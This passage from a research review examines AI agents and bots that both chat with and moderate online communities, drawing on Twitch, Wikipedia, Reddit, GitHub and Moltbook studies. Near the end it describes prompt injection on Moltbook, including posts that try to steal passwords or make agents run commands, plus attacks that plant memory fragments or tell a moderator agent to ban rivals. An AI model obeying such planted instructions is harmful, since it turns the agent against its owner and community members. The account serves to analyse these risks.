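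The exception for purely administrative contact covers both warnings and advice on the site's norms. Without it, an editor could disqualify every administrator in turn by arguing with their warnings. Minor or obvious edits that show no bias do not make an administrator involved either. Involved administrators may act in straightforward cases such as blatant vandalism, but the policy still recommends passing the case to a colleague if the administrator might appear to be involved.

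Ravelry's debate group disqualified moderators only from threads they had taken part in, whereas Wikipedia disqualifies administrators who have a history with the people or the subject. Wikipedia's rule covers grudges that carry over from one page to another, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to decide whether an old disagreement still counts. It also needs enough uninvolved colleagues to take over, which a subreddit with two moderators may not have.

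The rule reflects long experience, but it is not evidence of how often involved administrators judge badly. It also cannot prevent the kind of bias that Shen and colleagues found, because an administrator can dislike a view without having argued about it.

### What could carry over to an AI agent

The findings about bans are the most likely to apply to an AI agent, since bots probably issued most of the bans on Twitch. Two possible sources of bias on Ravelry should also apply, because they don't originate with the moderator. If members mostly report unpopular people, an agent that works through the reports will mostly sanction unpopular people. A vague civility rule leaves the agent to choose an interpretation, which it may apply to thousands of posts before anybody objects.

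The effect of setting an example is less certain. Twitch users copied people with standing in their own channel, and the Turbo result suggests that a badge alone does not give someone that standing. Members might accept an agent that has answered their questions for a year as a fellow member, or they might always see it as part of the site's software. If they do copy it, they may copy its faults too, so an agent that is curt with people who disagree could make the whole forum more curt.

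Whether the Reddit result applies to agents depends on why the active moderators were popular. If it was because they knew the community, an agent could acquire much of that knowledge from the archives. If it was because members could hold them accountable, the benefit would depend on whether questioning the agent could change anything. But members may have liked seeing a familiar person volunteer, which an agent cannot offer. The most successful appointees had also been active before they had any power. An agent that an operator makes a moderator on its first day has no such history, so the finding is weak evidence about how it would do.

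Guilt, exhaustion and the wish for thanks depend on the moderator being a person. Handing the worst messages to an agent could spare volunteers distress. But some of these feelings also restrain moderators. One of Wohn's interviewees was at first "terrified" of banning somebody who did not deserve it. An operator would have to replace that hesitation with explicit limits on what the agent may do.

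The problem with a permanent moderator badge applies at least as strongly to an agent that always posts from an account that can ban members.

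## Scripted bots that chat and enforce rules

Programs combined chat with enforcement long before language models. By the late 1990s, bots on Internet Relay Chat, an early system of text chatrooms, handled some moderation, answered commands and posted messages at set intervals. In their 2018 study of Twitch, Seering and colleagues point out that its chat uses the same technology, which is probably why its bots do the same mix of jobs. None of these bots could follow an argument. Research on them is now historical, but it covers millions of messages from communities where an account that posted in the chat could also punish people.

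### Greetings and bans from one account

Seering and colleagues collected every message sent in 125 Twitch channels over 104 hours in April 2018, about 7.1 million messages. Bots sent only 2% of them, but there were so few bots that the average bot sent far more messages than the average member of any human group.

| Type of channel | Bots | Moderators | Paying subscribers | Regular users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
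| Gaming | 22.42 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Daily life | 6.79 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Art and music | 2.51 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Talk shows | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The figures are average messages per account per hour. They overstate how much the humans talked because they exclude viewers who never posted. The gap was smallest in talk shows, where hosts can answer the chat themselves. Seering and colleagues suspect that bots stand in for streamers who are too busy playing a game to reply.

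The researchers watched 100 channels for 15 minutes each to find out what the bots posted, then trained a classifier, which labelled 84% of a test sample correctly. They found five kinds of message. The bots shared information, such as the streamer's schedule, and explained moderation by stating a rule or telling off a particular user. They also engaged viewers with welcomes and memes, ran small games in which viewers gambled with points, and promoted the streamer's shop or social media.

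One account could send both welcomes and warnings. Moobot, which was active in 17 of the 100 channels, had one settings page for greeting new followers and another for filtering the chat. It could therefore welcome a viewer and, a minute later, warn them for typing in capitals.

The punishments were harder to trace. When someone got a ban or a "timeout" (a temporary block from chatting), their message disappeared, and other viewers could not tell who had acted unless a bot posted an explanation. Only the channel's moderators could look that up, so the researchers assumed that a bot had acted whenever the punishment came within 1.6 seconds of the message. By that estimate, bots issued 8,915 bans and timeouts in the largest channels and humans issued 1,489, while in the daily-life channels humans issued slightly more than half. Twitch is therefore a weak test of how people feel about an enforcer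 that also chats, because viewers could not know that the account greeting them had just banned somebody else unless the bot posted an explanation.

The bots also treated some viewers more leniently than others. Streamers could exempt trusted regulars from some filters, and one bot warned viewers that only subscribers could post links without permission. Human moderators rarely admit to going easy on regulars, but here the streamer had made the leniency a rule and the bot announced it, so other viewers at least had a stated rule to object to.

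Viewers rarely talked to the bots, and on a given day fewer than one user in 10,000 addressed a bot by name. They used commands instead, such as "!keyboard" to find out which keyboard the streamer owned, but even in gaming channels the average user typed only one command every 250 hours. Seering and colleagues argue that the bots could still affect the tone of a chat by posting so many messages, since Twitch users copy what they see. But the earlier evidence was mainly of users copying other people, and this study did not test whether viewers copied bots.

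### A bot that took part without enforcing

*It Takes a Village* (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2020) describes a much more sociable bot, BabyBot, which spent three weeks in a small Twitch channel in 2019 and had no power over anyone there. It was designed to "grow up" from a baby to a teenager over ten broadcasts. As a baby, it gurgled and asked viewers to feed it, hold it or sing to it. Later it asked questions about members and used whole sentences.

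Some of BabyBot's messages, including some of its questions, were scripted. It generated others from the channel's chat using a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on what has tended to follow the previous ones. The researchers kept messages with banned words out of its vocabulary, and one of them watched the bot whenever it was running. They had chosen a friendly community with 10 to 30 viewers at a time, most of whom knew one another.

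Over the three weeks, 46 people posted 5,716 messages, and 18 of them interacted directly with BabyBot, which posted 1,154 messages, more than half of them unprompted. Members tested it at first, often by insulting or threatening it as a joke, and one wrote that they were pouring scalding water on it. The abuse faded as they got used to the bot. They held a poll and renamed it PeteBot, a regular bought it a $5 subscription to the channel, and people began to include it when they said hello.

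Members enforced norms on the bot by telling it off for bad behaviour and trying to un-teach what others had taught it. They also scolded anyone who lied in answer to its questions. Seering and colleagues suggest making such rebukes a formal feature, which would both correct the bot and show newcomers how to behave. The bot could also ask why something was wrong, so that members would have to spell out their norms.

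This would probably not work as well if the bot could ban people, because members might hesitate to tell it off. The joke threats would also become a problem. A simple filter would treat them as real abuse, and a bot that ignored abuse aimed at itself would be applying a different standard from the one it applied to others.

The channel already had Nightbot, a popular bot that did some simple moderation, ran small games and promoted the streamer. Members saw Nightbot, which mostly posted routine notices, as a tool and BabyBot as something to talk to. The researchers attributed this difference at least partly to BabyBot's personality and greater interactivity. The study does not show whether Nightbot's enforcement also contributed, because the two bots differed in almost every other way and the researchers did not test a BabyBot that could issue timeouts. They acknowledge that some of the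 warmth toward BabyBot may have come from novelty, and that members never quite treated it as they treated each other.

### Servants and police on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots have talk pages, where editors can thank them, report errors or complain. *Collaboration et automatisation dans le transfert de connaissances* (Clément, 2015) used these pages to study how people react to different kinds of bot. The work, done with Matthieu Guitton, covered 50 bots on the English-language site in 2012 and included 2,353 discussions with 6,528 posts. People other than the bots' owners and the regulars who watched the pages wrote 3,976 of those posts.

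Clément and Guitton classified each bot by its job, how visible its edits were, whether it acted without being asked, how far it evaluated other people's contributions, and whether its owner was an administrator. Thirteen bots in the sample were "servants", which did repetitive work in the background, such as correcting links. Nine were "policing" bots, which were run by administrators and applied the site's rules to other people's edits, visibly and with more autonomy than the servants. The remaining bots fitted neither type.

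Servant bots attracted little comment. Policing bots drew more general criticism than other bots, but also more thanks, including from an editor who wrote "Good catch you silly robot". They also drew more posts in which editors justified themselves, although the bots could not read them. One editor assured a bot that the subject of an article was real and promised to add more sources.

A broader comparison of all the bots that constrained editors with all those that helped them suggests that enforcement increases the number of posts a bot receives more than the share that are negative. The constraining bots received an average of 29 negative posts each, compared with 13 for the helpful ones. But the constraining bots also received nearly twice as many posts overall, so their negative share was only slightly higher, at about 25% compared with 21%.

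Clément and Guitton were surprised by how well editors accepted the bots, and they argue that most disputes were about Wikipedia's norms rather than the bots applying them. But the bots may well have been less accepted than the study suggests. It left out Yobot, the site's most active bot, because its edits had caused repeated conflicts and administrators had blocked it twice. Editors who gave up on Wikipedia after a bot reverted their work may never have found its talk page. According to Clément, most conflicts involved occasional contributors, for whom a bot was often the authority on what they could do, while established editors saw bots mainly as useful tools.

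Humans were also easy to reach. More than half of the bots shared a talk page with their owner, and owners wrote 1,939 of the posts. A bot could not reinstate a correction that a human had undone. The owners also policed each other. On their noticeboard, they worried about staying within the community's consensus, and they occasionally removed one of their own. Editors may have accepted the policing bots because of these safeguards. If so, we can infer little from the result about an agent that runs without them.

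In *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Ribes (2010) reconstructed how a network of people and programs identified and banned one vandal. They used trace ethnography, which pieces together events from the records that people and software leave behind, including Wikipedia's before-and-after record of every edit. Some vandal-fighting programs rank new edits by signs of possible vandalism, such as obscenities or earlier warnings to the same editor. A human can undo an edit with one click, and the program then posts a standard warning. The next person to deal with that editor can see the warning and respond more firmly.

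*The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* describes this as distributed cognition, because many participants and their tools contribute to the judgment that someone is a vandal. The case shows that a ban can involve several people, each of whom might notice a mistake, though one case cannot show how often the process goes wrong. A dual-role agent could spot the edit, argue with its author, issue the warnings and impose the ban by itself, and nobody else would need to look at the evidence.

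### How people deal with one another when bots are around

Bots may also change how members treat each other. Safadi, Lalor and Berente (2024) analysed almost 70 million Reddit posts to see how human interaction varied with bot activity. According to Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection*, the data came from communities where bot activity had grown between 2005 and 2019. The researchers distinguished reflexive bots, which members set up to reply to certain posts, from supervisory bots, which moderators set up to enforce rules. WikiTextBot, a reflexive bot, answered any post linking to Wikipedia with a summary of the page.

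The two types had different effects on the network of replies between humans. Reflexive bots reduced direct reciprocity, in which one person replies to another and gets a reply back. They increased generalised reciprocity, in which people who have received something from one member give something to a different one. Members ended up in contact with more people but had fewer real exchanges with them. Lalor attributes this to bots often replying where a second human might have continued the conversation.

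Supervisory bots weakened preferential attachment, the tendency of well-connected people to attract still more connections. Moderators and other leading members became less central, apparently because they had less need to work together to establish and enforce norms. This might weaken an entrenched clique's control, but it might also leave newcomers with fewer familiar people to ask or imitate. Reply networks cannot show which of these happened, or whether enforcement became fairer.

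*The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (Safadi, Lalor and Berente, 2021), an earlier conference version, also found that supervisory bots reduced the breadth of discussion. Some narrowing is expected when a bot deletes off-topic posts. A bot that both joined conversations and removed posts would belong to both of the study's categories, and its effects might not be the sum of the effects of each. For example, members might abandon an exchange sooner when the bot interrupting it can also delete their replies.

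*When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of bots in open-source software, which programmers develop together in public. The study followed 2,991 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for two years before and after each adopted its first regular bot. In 78% of the projects, the bot did routine technical work, such as proposing updates. In 20%, it decided on people's contributions, for example by merging changes that met set conditions. The remaining bots greeted newcomers, managed labels or closed inactive discussions.

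Shi and Gong found that the same people worked together more consistently in the year after adoption than in the year before. An index of how far the contributors stayed the same over time, excluding bots, rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Chains in which contributors overwrote each other's recent lines of code, the study's measure of conflict, became almost two-thirds less common. The changes began abruptly in the month of adoption and appeared with all three kinds of bot, so they did not seem to depend on whether the bot could make decisions.

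The study had no comparison group of projects without bots. Conflict had been rising before adoption, so some projects may have brought in a bot when conflict was at its peak and would have calmed down anyway. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and that the other measures jumped in the same month. They accept that these changes could still be due to a new maintainer who introduced a bot along with other reforms.

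Projects also had less conflict where bots addressed people by name, but this mostly reflected the choice of bot, since the message templates of one popular program, Mergify, mention reviewers. These findings are not evidence about sanctions, because a bot that declines to merge code is not punishing the programmer, and Shi and Gong did not measure authority, legitimacy or sanctioning.

The Reddit and GitHub results are less contradictory than they look. Shi and Gong cite earlier research in which code-review bots sped up the work but reduced discussion between humans. Programmers can talk less and still work together on a shared project, but members of a discussion forum share little besides their conversations.

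### Why logs cannot isolate the effect of combining roles

Logs can show how often a bot posts, how fast it acts and whether people reply to each other less after it arrives, without relying on anybody's memory. They are worse at showing what an action meant. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied conflicts between bots meant to help Wikipedia, but according to Shi and Gong, later research found that much of this apparent fighting was routine coordination.

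To isolate the effect of combining roles, researchers would have to compare a bot that only chats, one that only enforces and one that does both, in otherwise similar communities. Existing logs do not provide this comparison because communities choose bots to suit their circumstances, so the members' moods, the amount of rule-breaking and the bot's powers all vary together. For example, a streamer whose chat is full of spam will turn on more filters, and viewers there may be ruder to the bot whatever it does.

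An experiment on Twitch could have separated the effects of chatting from those of enforcing rules. Moobot had separate settings for greetings and filters, so researchers could have randomly assigned willing streamers to turn on greetings, filters or both. They could then have compared how often viewers broke the rules, complained about the bot or stopped posting. Using two accounts in some channels would also have shown whether viewers respond differently when greetings and warnings come from the same account.

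### What language models have changed

Even that experiment would have left out the most difficult case, in which the enforcer has an opinion. A Twitch bot that announced the streamer's schedule had no position to defend, and a viewer who disputed it got no answer. Scripted bots could barely act as judges in their own disputes, so the absence of this problem from these studies is no reason to expect that language-model agents will avoid it.

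Scripted bots were also predictable. Viewers could learn exactly how many capital letters would trigger a warning, and Shi and Gong think this predictability helped bots become a stable part of a project. They say that applying their findings to more capable agents would be conjecture. A system that judges the intent behind a post, as Reddit's Rules Hub tries to do, can avoid a filter's cruder mistakes, but members will find it harder to tell in advance what it will allow. An exemption for regulars may also be harder to spot if it comes from how the model interprets their tone rather than from a setting the streamer has ticked.

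BabyBot learned much of its language from its community, and members enjoyed recognising their own words in its posts. They were most engaged when it almost made sense, more so than when it sounded like another user. A new bot built on a language model is fluent from its first message, which makes it more useful to a newcomer with a question but gives members less of a part in its development.

The owner of a language-model agent may also never see complaints about it, because the agent can answer them itself, immediately and politely. By contrast, an editor who wrote to a Wikipedia bot in 2012 often heard back from its owner, who could change the program.

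## Language-model agents in live communities

The clearest known case of a dual-role agent comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. The agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while humans may only watch. Matt Schlicht launched the site in January 2026. He says he then left most of its daily running, including moderation, to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which also welcomed newcomers and made announcements.

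### What is known about Clawd Clawderberg

Schlicht started with a new computer and OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model running in the background and lets it act through tools. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* that he wanted the agent to do something more ambitious than answer email. He explained his idea for Moltbook to the agent, and they soon had a working prototype, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

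Schlicht told NBC News, in an interview quoted in The Week's *Moltbook*, that the agent was "looking at all the new posts", greeting members and making announcements. He added, "I have no idea what he's doing." He had given the agent the ability to run the site and left it to do so.

Anyone could see that the site was busy. Five days after Schlicht began work on it, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents as users, and they had posted more than 124,000 times. But the claim that an agent ran the site by itself rests on Schlicht's word, and he had a reason to make agents sound capable because his company, Octane AI, sells them to online shops. Lichtenberg raises the possibility that Moltbook was partly a marketing exercise. If Schlicht does not know what his agent is doing, he also cannot say whether it moderates fairly.

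A log of Clawd Clawderberg's removals and bans would help researchers check whether the agent treated Moltbook's critics more harshly than its admirers. The closest substitute is the collection of 1.3 million Moltbook posts that *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses. About one in ten of these posts carries a spam label, but the labels do not show whether the agent, an automatic filter or a person applied them, so researchers cannot use them to make this comparison.

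The agent's known contributions to conversation were also part of its official role. A welcome message is closer to what Moobot posted on Twitch than to an argument about bottle pressure, and nothing in Schlicht's description suggests that the agent took sides in members' debates. Moltbook shows that an operator has given one agent both roles in public, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when those roles conflict.

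Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). A few days later, the site revised its terms of service. According to Digital Today, the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do and grant the agents no legal rights. According to AI News, they replaced five rules under which agents and their owners shared responsibility more loosely. It is unclear whether Clawd Clawderberg kept its duties under Meta.

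Terms like these establish who is responsible when a member's agent posts abuse. They help less with an administrator agent, because the site itself operates it. A member the agent banned by mistake would have to appeal to the company that deployed it.

### How the other agents take part

Most of Moltbook's ordinary members also run on OpenClaw. An owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, which tells the agent to fetch a second file, a checklist called heartbeat.md, from the site's server every 30 minutes. Following the checklist, the agent looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next check. A third file lists limits on what members may do.

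Moltbook can change the behaviour of its whole membership by editing one file, which no human forum can do. This makes the site an odd place to look for norms, because when many agents start doing the same thing on the same day, they may have learned it from each other or downloaded it from that file.

### Did ordinary agents enforce norms?

Ordinary members of Moltbook cannot ban anyone, but they can downvote a post or tell its author off. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

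Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for enforcement in the wording of replies. They searched 39,026 posts for instructional wording, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found it in 18.4%. They then sorted 5,712 comments by keyword, counting a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". These comments made up a larger share of replies to posts with instructional wording than of replies to other posts. Abusive replies were rare in both groups.

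Real warnings would be reassuring, because an agent may carry out instructions that it reads, and a harmful instruction could damage its owner's computer. But a keyword search cannot distinguish a warning to the author from agreement with an author who is discussing a risk. Posts that contain commands are also more likely to be technical, and "unsafe" and "risky" are ordinary words in technical discussion. The archive held only about one comment for every seven posts, whereas larger collections from the same site held three to five comments per post, so the archive probably missed most replies.

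*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reactions to one unpopular practice. In February, agents began flooding the site with posts in mbc-20, a fixed code for creating and trading digital tokens. On 9 February they published 356,389 such posts, 96% of that day's total. Among 160 communities with no stated interest in these schemes, the researchers found 90 with posts that discussed the protocol in ordinary language. Of the 30 communities in this group that the protocol had reached, 21 had at least one complaint. Complaints also appeared in 30 of the other 60, which the protocol had not reached. The researchers interpret this as enforcement across community boundaries.

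The proportions are smaller if we include the 17 other communities that the protocol reached but that did not discuss it. About a third of all 160 communities complained, and a single post was enough for a community to count. There were 305 complaints after duplicates were removed, compared with nearly 600,000 protocol posts. Most importantly, an agent that tells its own community "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (chunks of code) has not penalized the agents responsible. The complaints are good evidence that agents can state a norm, but much weaker evidence that they enforce it.

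Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 40 days of votes and replies on Moltbook. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 (0.016%) had received a downvote. The researchers compare this share of comments with the share of votes on Reddit that are downvotes, typically 10% to 20%. Measured as a share of votes, downvotes on Moltbook were about 0.1% for comments and 0.6% for posts, still far below Reddit's level. The ten accounts that published the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

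Their other measure is less convincing. They used a program to classify how each comment related to the message it answered, and it labelled only 0.01% of the relations as conflicts. The program was trained on human debates, and the researchers accept that it may misclassify agents' comments. Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for open hostility and found it in 3.6% of comments even under posts that were not hostile. Hostility and disagreement are different, but it seems unlikely that agents would be openly hostile hundreds of times as often as they disagreed.

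| Study | Sample | What would count as enforcement | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments | Replies with cautionary words | More common under posts that give instructions |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments | Posts complaining about the mbc-20 protocol | Complaints in 51 of the 90 communities that discussed it |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments | Downvotes and replies that disagree | Close to none |

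Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Manik and Wang counted any cautionary phrase, Feng and colleagues counted any complaint, and Zerhoudi and colleagues mostly looked for actions with consequences, such as a downvote that lowers a post's score, so all of their results could be correct. Language models are trained on many human complaints about spam and will produce similar ones, but an agent acts by following its checklist, which for most of this period had no step for voting. The lack of downvotes is therefore poor evidence that agents tolerated the spam.

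The samples also differ. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million Moltbook posts and finds many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few very popular posts and attention that fades with time. A site can have these patterns whether or not its members hold each other to any standard, so they do not show whether Moltbook's agents do.

### Whether a challenged agent answers

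A rebuke has little effect on an agent that never reads it. On Moltbook, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined what happened when one agent challenged another and compared it with challenges between people on Reddit.

The researchers matched five Moltbook communities with subreddits on similar topics. For example, they paired a philosophy community with a philosophy subreddit, and a community about building things with a subreddit about building computers. The Reddit comments came from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. The researchers searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find challenges, then checked whether anyone replied and whether the challenged author came back.

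The challenged author returned after 40.9% of challenges on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. Counting replies from anyone, 58.8% of challenges on Reddit and 1.8% on Moltbook got a response. The researchers also counted complete corrections, in which the author returned, the exchange continued and the author clarified, conceded or gave evidence. Using a language model to classify the exchanges, they found complete corrections in 34.4% of a sample of 500 Reddit challenges and in 4 of 1,005 (0.4%) on Moltbook.

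Only about 22% of the challenges that the search phrases found on Moltbook were real, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap in replies from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. Reddit's greater age does not explain the rest, because the gap remained when the researchers used only the first six months of each subreddit.

Most of the difference has little to do with criticism, because authors on Moltbook rarely came back for any reason. In the five Moltbook communities, 6.4% of comments were replies to another comment, compared with 66.3% on Reddit. Even on Reddit, a challenge made the author only about six percentage points more likely to return than an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread.

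Zhang, Chu and colleagues then ran a controlled test of whether the models or the site were responsible. They presented four language models with challenges and varied three conditions: whether the model could see the challenge's text, whether it received a notification, and whether it could take more than one turn. They ran every combination at three randomness settings, which produced 48,000 responses, and searched these for phrases that usually signal a repair, such as "to clarify", "sorry" and "you're right".

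Seeing the challenge had the largest effect in three of the four models. It raised the rate of repair phrases by 7 percentage points in the least affected model and by 42 in the most affected. Notifications helped three models and slightly hurt the fourth. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, the researchers also showed GPT-5.4 an ordinary comment on the same topic. It used repair phrases in 7.3% of those cases, compared with 7.8% when it saw no reply and 40.9% when it saw the challenge.

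These results suggest that the agents on Moltbook could often have answered their critics if the site's software had shown them the criticism. The probe does not test whether they would have answered well. "You're right" counts as a repair whether or not the critic is right, so a model that gave in to every objection would score highly. Giving in this way would be a serious fault in a moderator, because any member could talk it out of a removal.

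Suppose the brewing forum's dual-role agent posts its sugar figure and, like most authors on Moltbook, never rereads the thread. It won't see the second member's correction until a third member reports that correction as abuse. By then the correction is in the moderation queue, already labelled as an offence. An operator could avoid this by showing the agent every reply to its own posts as it arrives.

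### Hard limits, checklist steps and advice

Agents on Moltbook also responded differently to different kinds of instruction. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and identified six changes that fell within their 40 days of data. They compared the week before each change with the week after, except for the last change, which had only four days of data after it.

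| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, with a 20-second wait between them | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on a new agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96 |
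| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167 |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser advice on whom to follow | Daily posts rose by 160%, and spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
| About 1 March | A rewritten checklist | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and soft advice does not. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. The researchers think agents follow the steps in the checklist and ignore recommendations written elsewhere.

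The limits on new agents are the best evidence for this. Activity fell by 88% almost at once, with nearly all of the fall in comments, and it is hard to think of another cause. But new agents still published an average of 3.57 posts on their first day, above the supposed maximum of three, so the limit cannot have held for all of them as the study measured it.

Other results fit the conclusion less well. The cryptocurrency ban was a sentence in an instruction file, much like the advice that agents had ignored. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but other posts in the main community also fell, so the cryptocurrency share of the total dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share rose to 53.1% after the changes of 25 February.

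The March checklist is the most direct test, and its results were mixed. It told agents not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts almost halved. It also told them to upvote anything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. It made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority, yet agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they had started, down from 13.1%. Four days may have been too short to see a change.

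None of these changes had a comparison group, since every agent read the same files, and new agents and spam arrived in waves throughout. The safest conclusion is that limits on what an agent can do are more reliable than requests about how it should behave, and that the position of a request matters. The agents kept their agreeable tone and similar vocabulary through all six revisions, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the underlying models.

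This casts doubt on whether instructions such as "be fair to members who disagree with you" would work for a dual-role agent. A required step, such as checking before each removal whether the agent has posted in the thread, is more likely to work. A permission system that blocks removals in threads where the agent has posted would not depend on the agent following instructions. The evidence is indirect. Moltbook's members had minimal instructions and little memory between visits, and an operator who had spent weeks configuring a single moderator might get better results from advice about fairness.

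Examples in instructions can also steer agents. Every sample post in Moltbook's instruction files went to the main community, and so did 63.4% of all posts. Token spam made up much of that share, so the examples were only part of the cause. But if a moderator agent's instructions illustrate a removal with a rude post by a newcomer, the agent might plausibly learn to judge newcomers more harshly than the operator intended.

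### Owners, impostors and hidden instructions

An agent on Moltbook takes instructions from its owner as well as from Moltbook's own files. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes three files that an owner typically writes or sets up. SOUL.md contains the agent's beliefs and personality, a local HEARTBEAT.md sets its routine, and MEMORY.md stores the information it carries from one session to the next. 10a Labs calls the result delegated agency, since the agent acts without supervision but within limits that a person has set.

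An agent can therefore answer to both its owner and the site. If the owner tells it to be provocative and the site tells it to be friendly, it faces the conflict between superiors that Kahn's team described in human organisations. The same could happen to a moderator agent that a volunteer sets up on a commercial platform. Members who objected to its conduct would not know whether to complain to the volunteer, the platform or the company that trained the model.

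Owners seem to have only loose control over their agents' everyday behaviour. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts and comments with the agents' public self-descriptions, using a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings would exceed. When paired with their own agent's description, only 5.8% of posts exceeded it, barely more than chance, although 11% of comments did. A public description is shorter than the owner's private files, so the comparison may miss some of the files' influence. It still suggests that a profile line such as "fair-minded moderator" would tell members little about how an agent will act.

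Feng and colleagues also compared what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post. For 71% of the 9,214 agents they could test, the later posts resembled the agent's description less. They attribute this to social reward, but the flood of token posts, which was unrelated to the agents' personalities, arrived in the middle of the same month and may explain some of the change. If reward does have this effect, the opinions that win upvotes for an agent that also moderates might gradually influence its idea of what belongs in the community.

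People can also post through agents' accounts. Moltbook asks posters to solve a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a person can pass the puzzle to a language model and then post what they like. 10a Labs cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve some human influence, and found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Any rebuke or complaint on the site may therefore have come from a human, which weakens the evidence that agents enforced norms by themselves. The evidence that they failed to is also weaker, because people or simple scripts may have written many of the posts whose authors never returned to defend them.

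In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking text in the hope that a language model will follow them. The problem is more serious for an agent with power over others. An agent that takes part in a forum reads what members write, and some of that may be aimed at the agent. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious posts, 1.48% of the total, included attempts to steal passwords and to make agents run commands on their owners' computers, often in the middle of normal technical discussion.

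On Moltbook, attackers usually targeted the agent owner's computer or data. If the agent reading the posts were a moderator, an attacker might instead tell it to ban a rival or overlook the attacker's own posts. A program that only enforces rules faces the same risk, because it also has to read posts. But an agent that converses tends to keep a memory of its conversations, which gives an attacker more time. Platformer quotes a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that attackers can plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory, where they later combine into a working instruction. A member could plant a few such fragments over weeks of friendly conversation with a dual-role agent.

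### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit has taken a more cautious approach with Rules Hub, the language-model tool that compares posts with the intent of a rule. The tool, which Reddit announced in August 2026, enforces rules but takes no part in conversation. Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators write the rules and choose whether the model sends a post that it detects as a breach to them for review, filters it, or removes it without human involvement.

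Rules Hub never posts opinions, so it has no answers of its own to defend, no regulars who thank it every week, and no warnings that members could mistake for opinions. Vague civility rules are still a problem, as they were on Ravelry, and it is still hard to predict what a language model will allow.

Moderators have more ways to check Rules Hub than Schlicht appears to have had with his agent. They can test a rule on old posts to see what it would have removed before they switch it on, and afterwards they can read logs that show why the system acted. Testing on old posts suits a tool that only judges posts, because its decisions don't change the posts being tested. It would be less informative for a dual-role agent, because the agent's own remarks change what members write next, and the old posts contain no arguments with the agent.

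Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities, then offered it to newly created subreddits, and plans a wider release later in 2026. Reddit says the tool is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Those communities have the most to moderate, and a wrong guess about a rule's intent would affect the most people there.

Members cannot discuss a removal with Rules Hub, but they can write to the human moderators, who can check the log. If the removal was automatic, the moderators have not yet taken a position on the post. On Moltbook, according to Schlicht, the agent that welcomed a new member would also decide whether that member could stay.

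## Experiments on how people respond to AI enforcers

Humans can only watch the agents on Moltbook, so the site offers little evidence of how people react when an AI rebukes them. Researchers have tested this more directly, mostly with counterspeech, a public reply that objects to harmful speech instead of removing it. Counterspeech is a mild sanction, and the AI accounts in these experiments had no power to impose a stronger one.

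### A rebuke from the platform's own bot

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, built a bot called Civilbot to see how its replies to hateful posts affected bystanders. They analysed results from 52 people in China, aged 18 to 27, who were interested in sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each participant chose eight questions on a mock-up of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Under each question they read neutral answers, a hateful one and then Civilbot's reply, completing a short survey before and after the reply.

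GPT-5 had written the replies in advance, and the researchers had checked them. Each reply was a question or a statement, friendly or hostile in tone, and based on reasoning or on emotion. The researchers added the tag "platform" to Civilbot's username to show that it was official. Civilbot did not chat, answer questions or remove anything.

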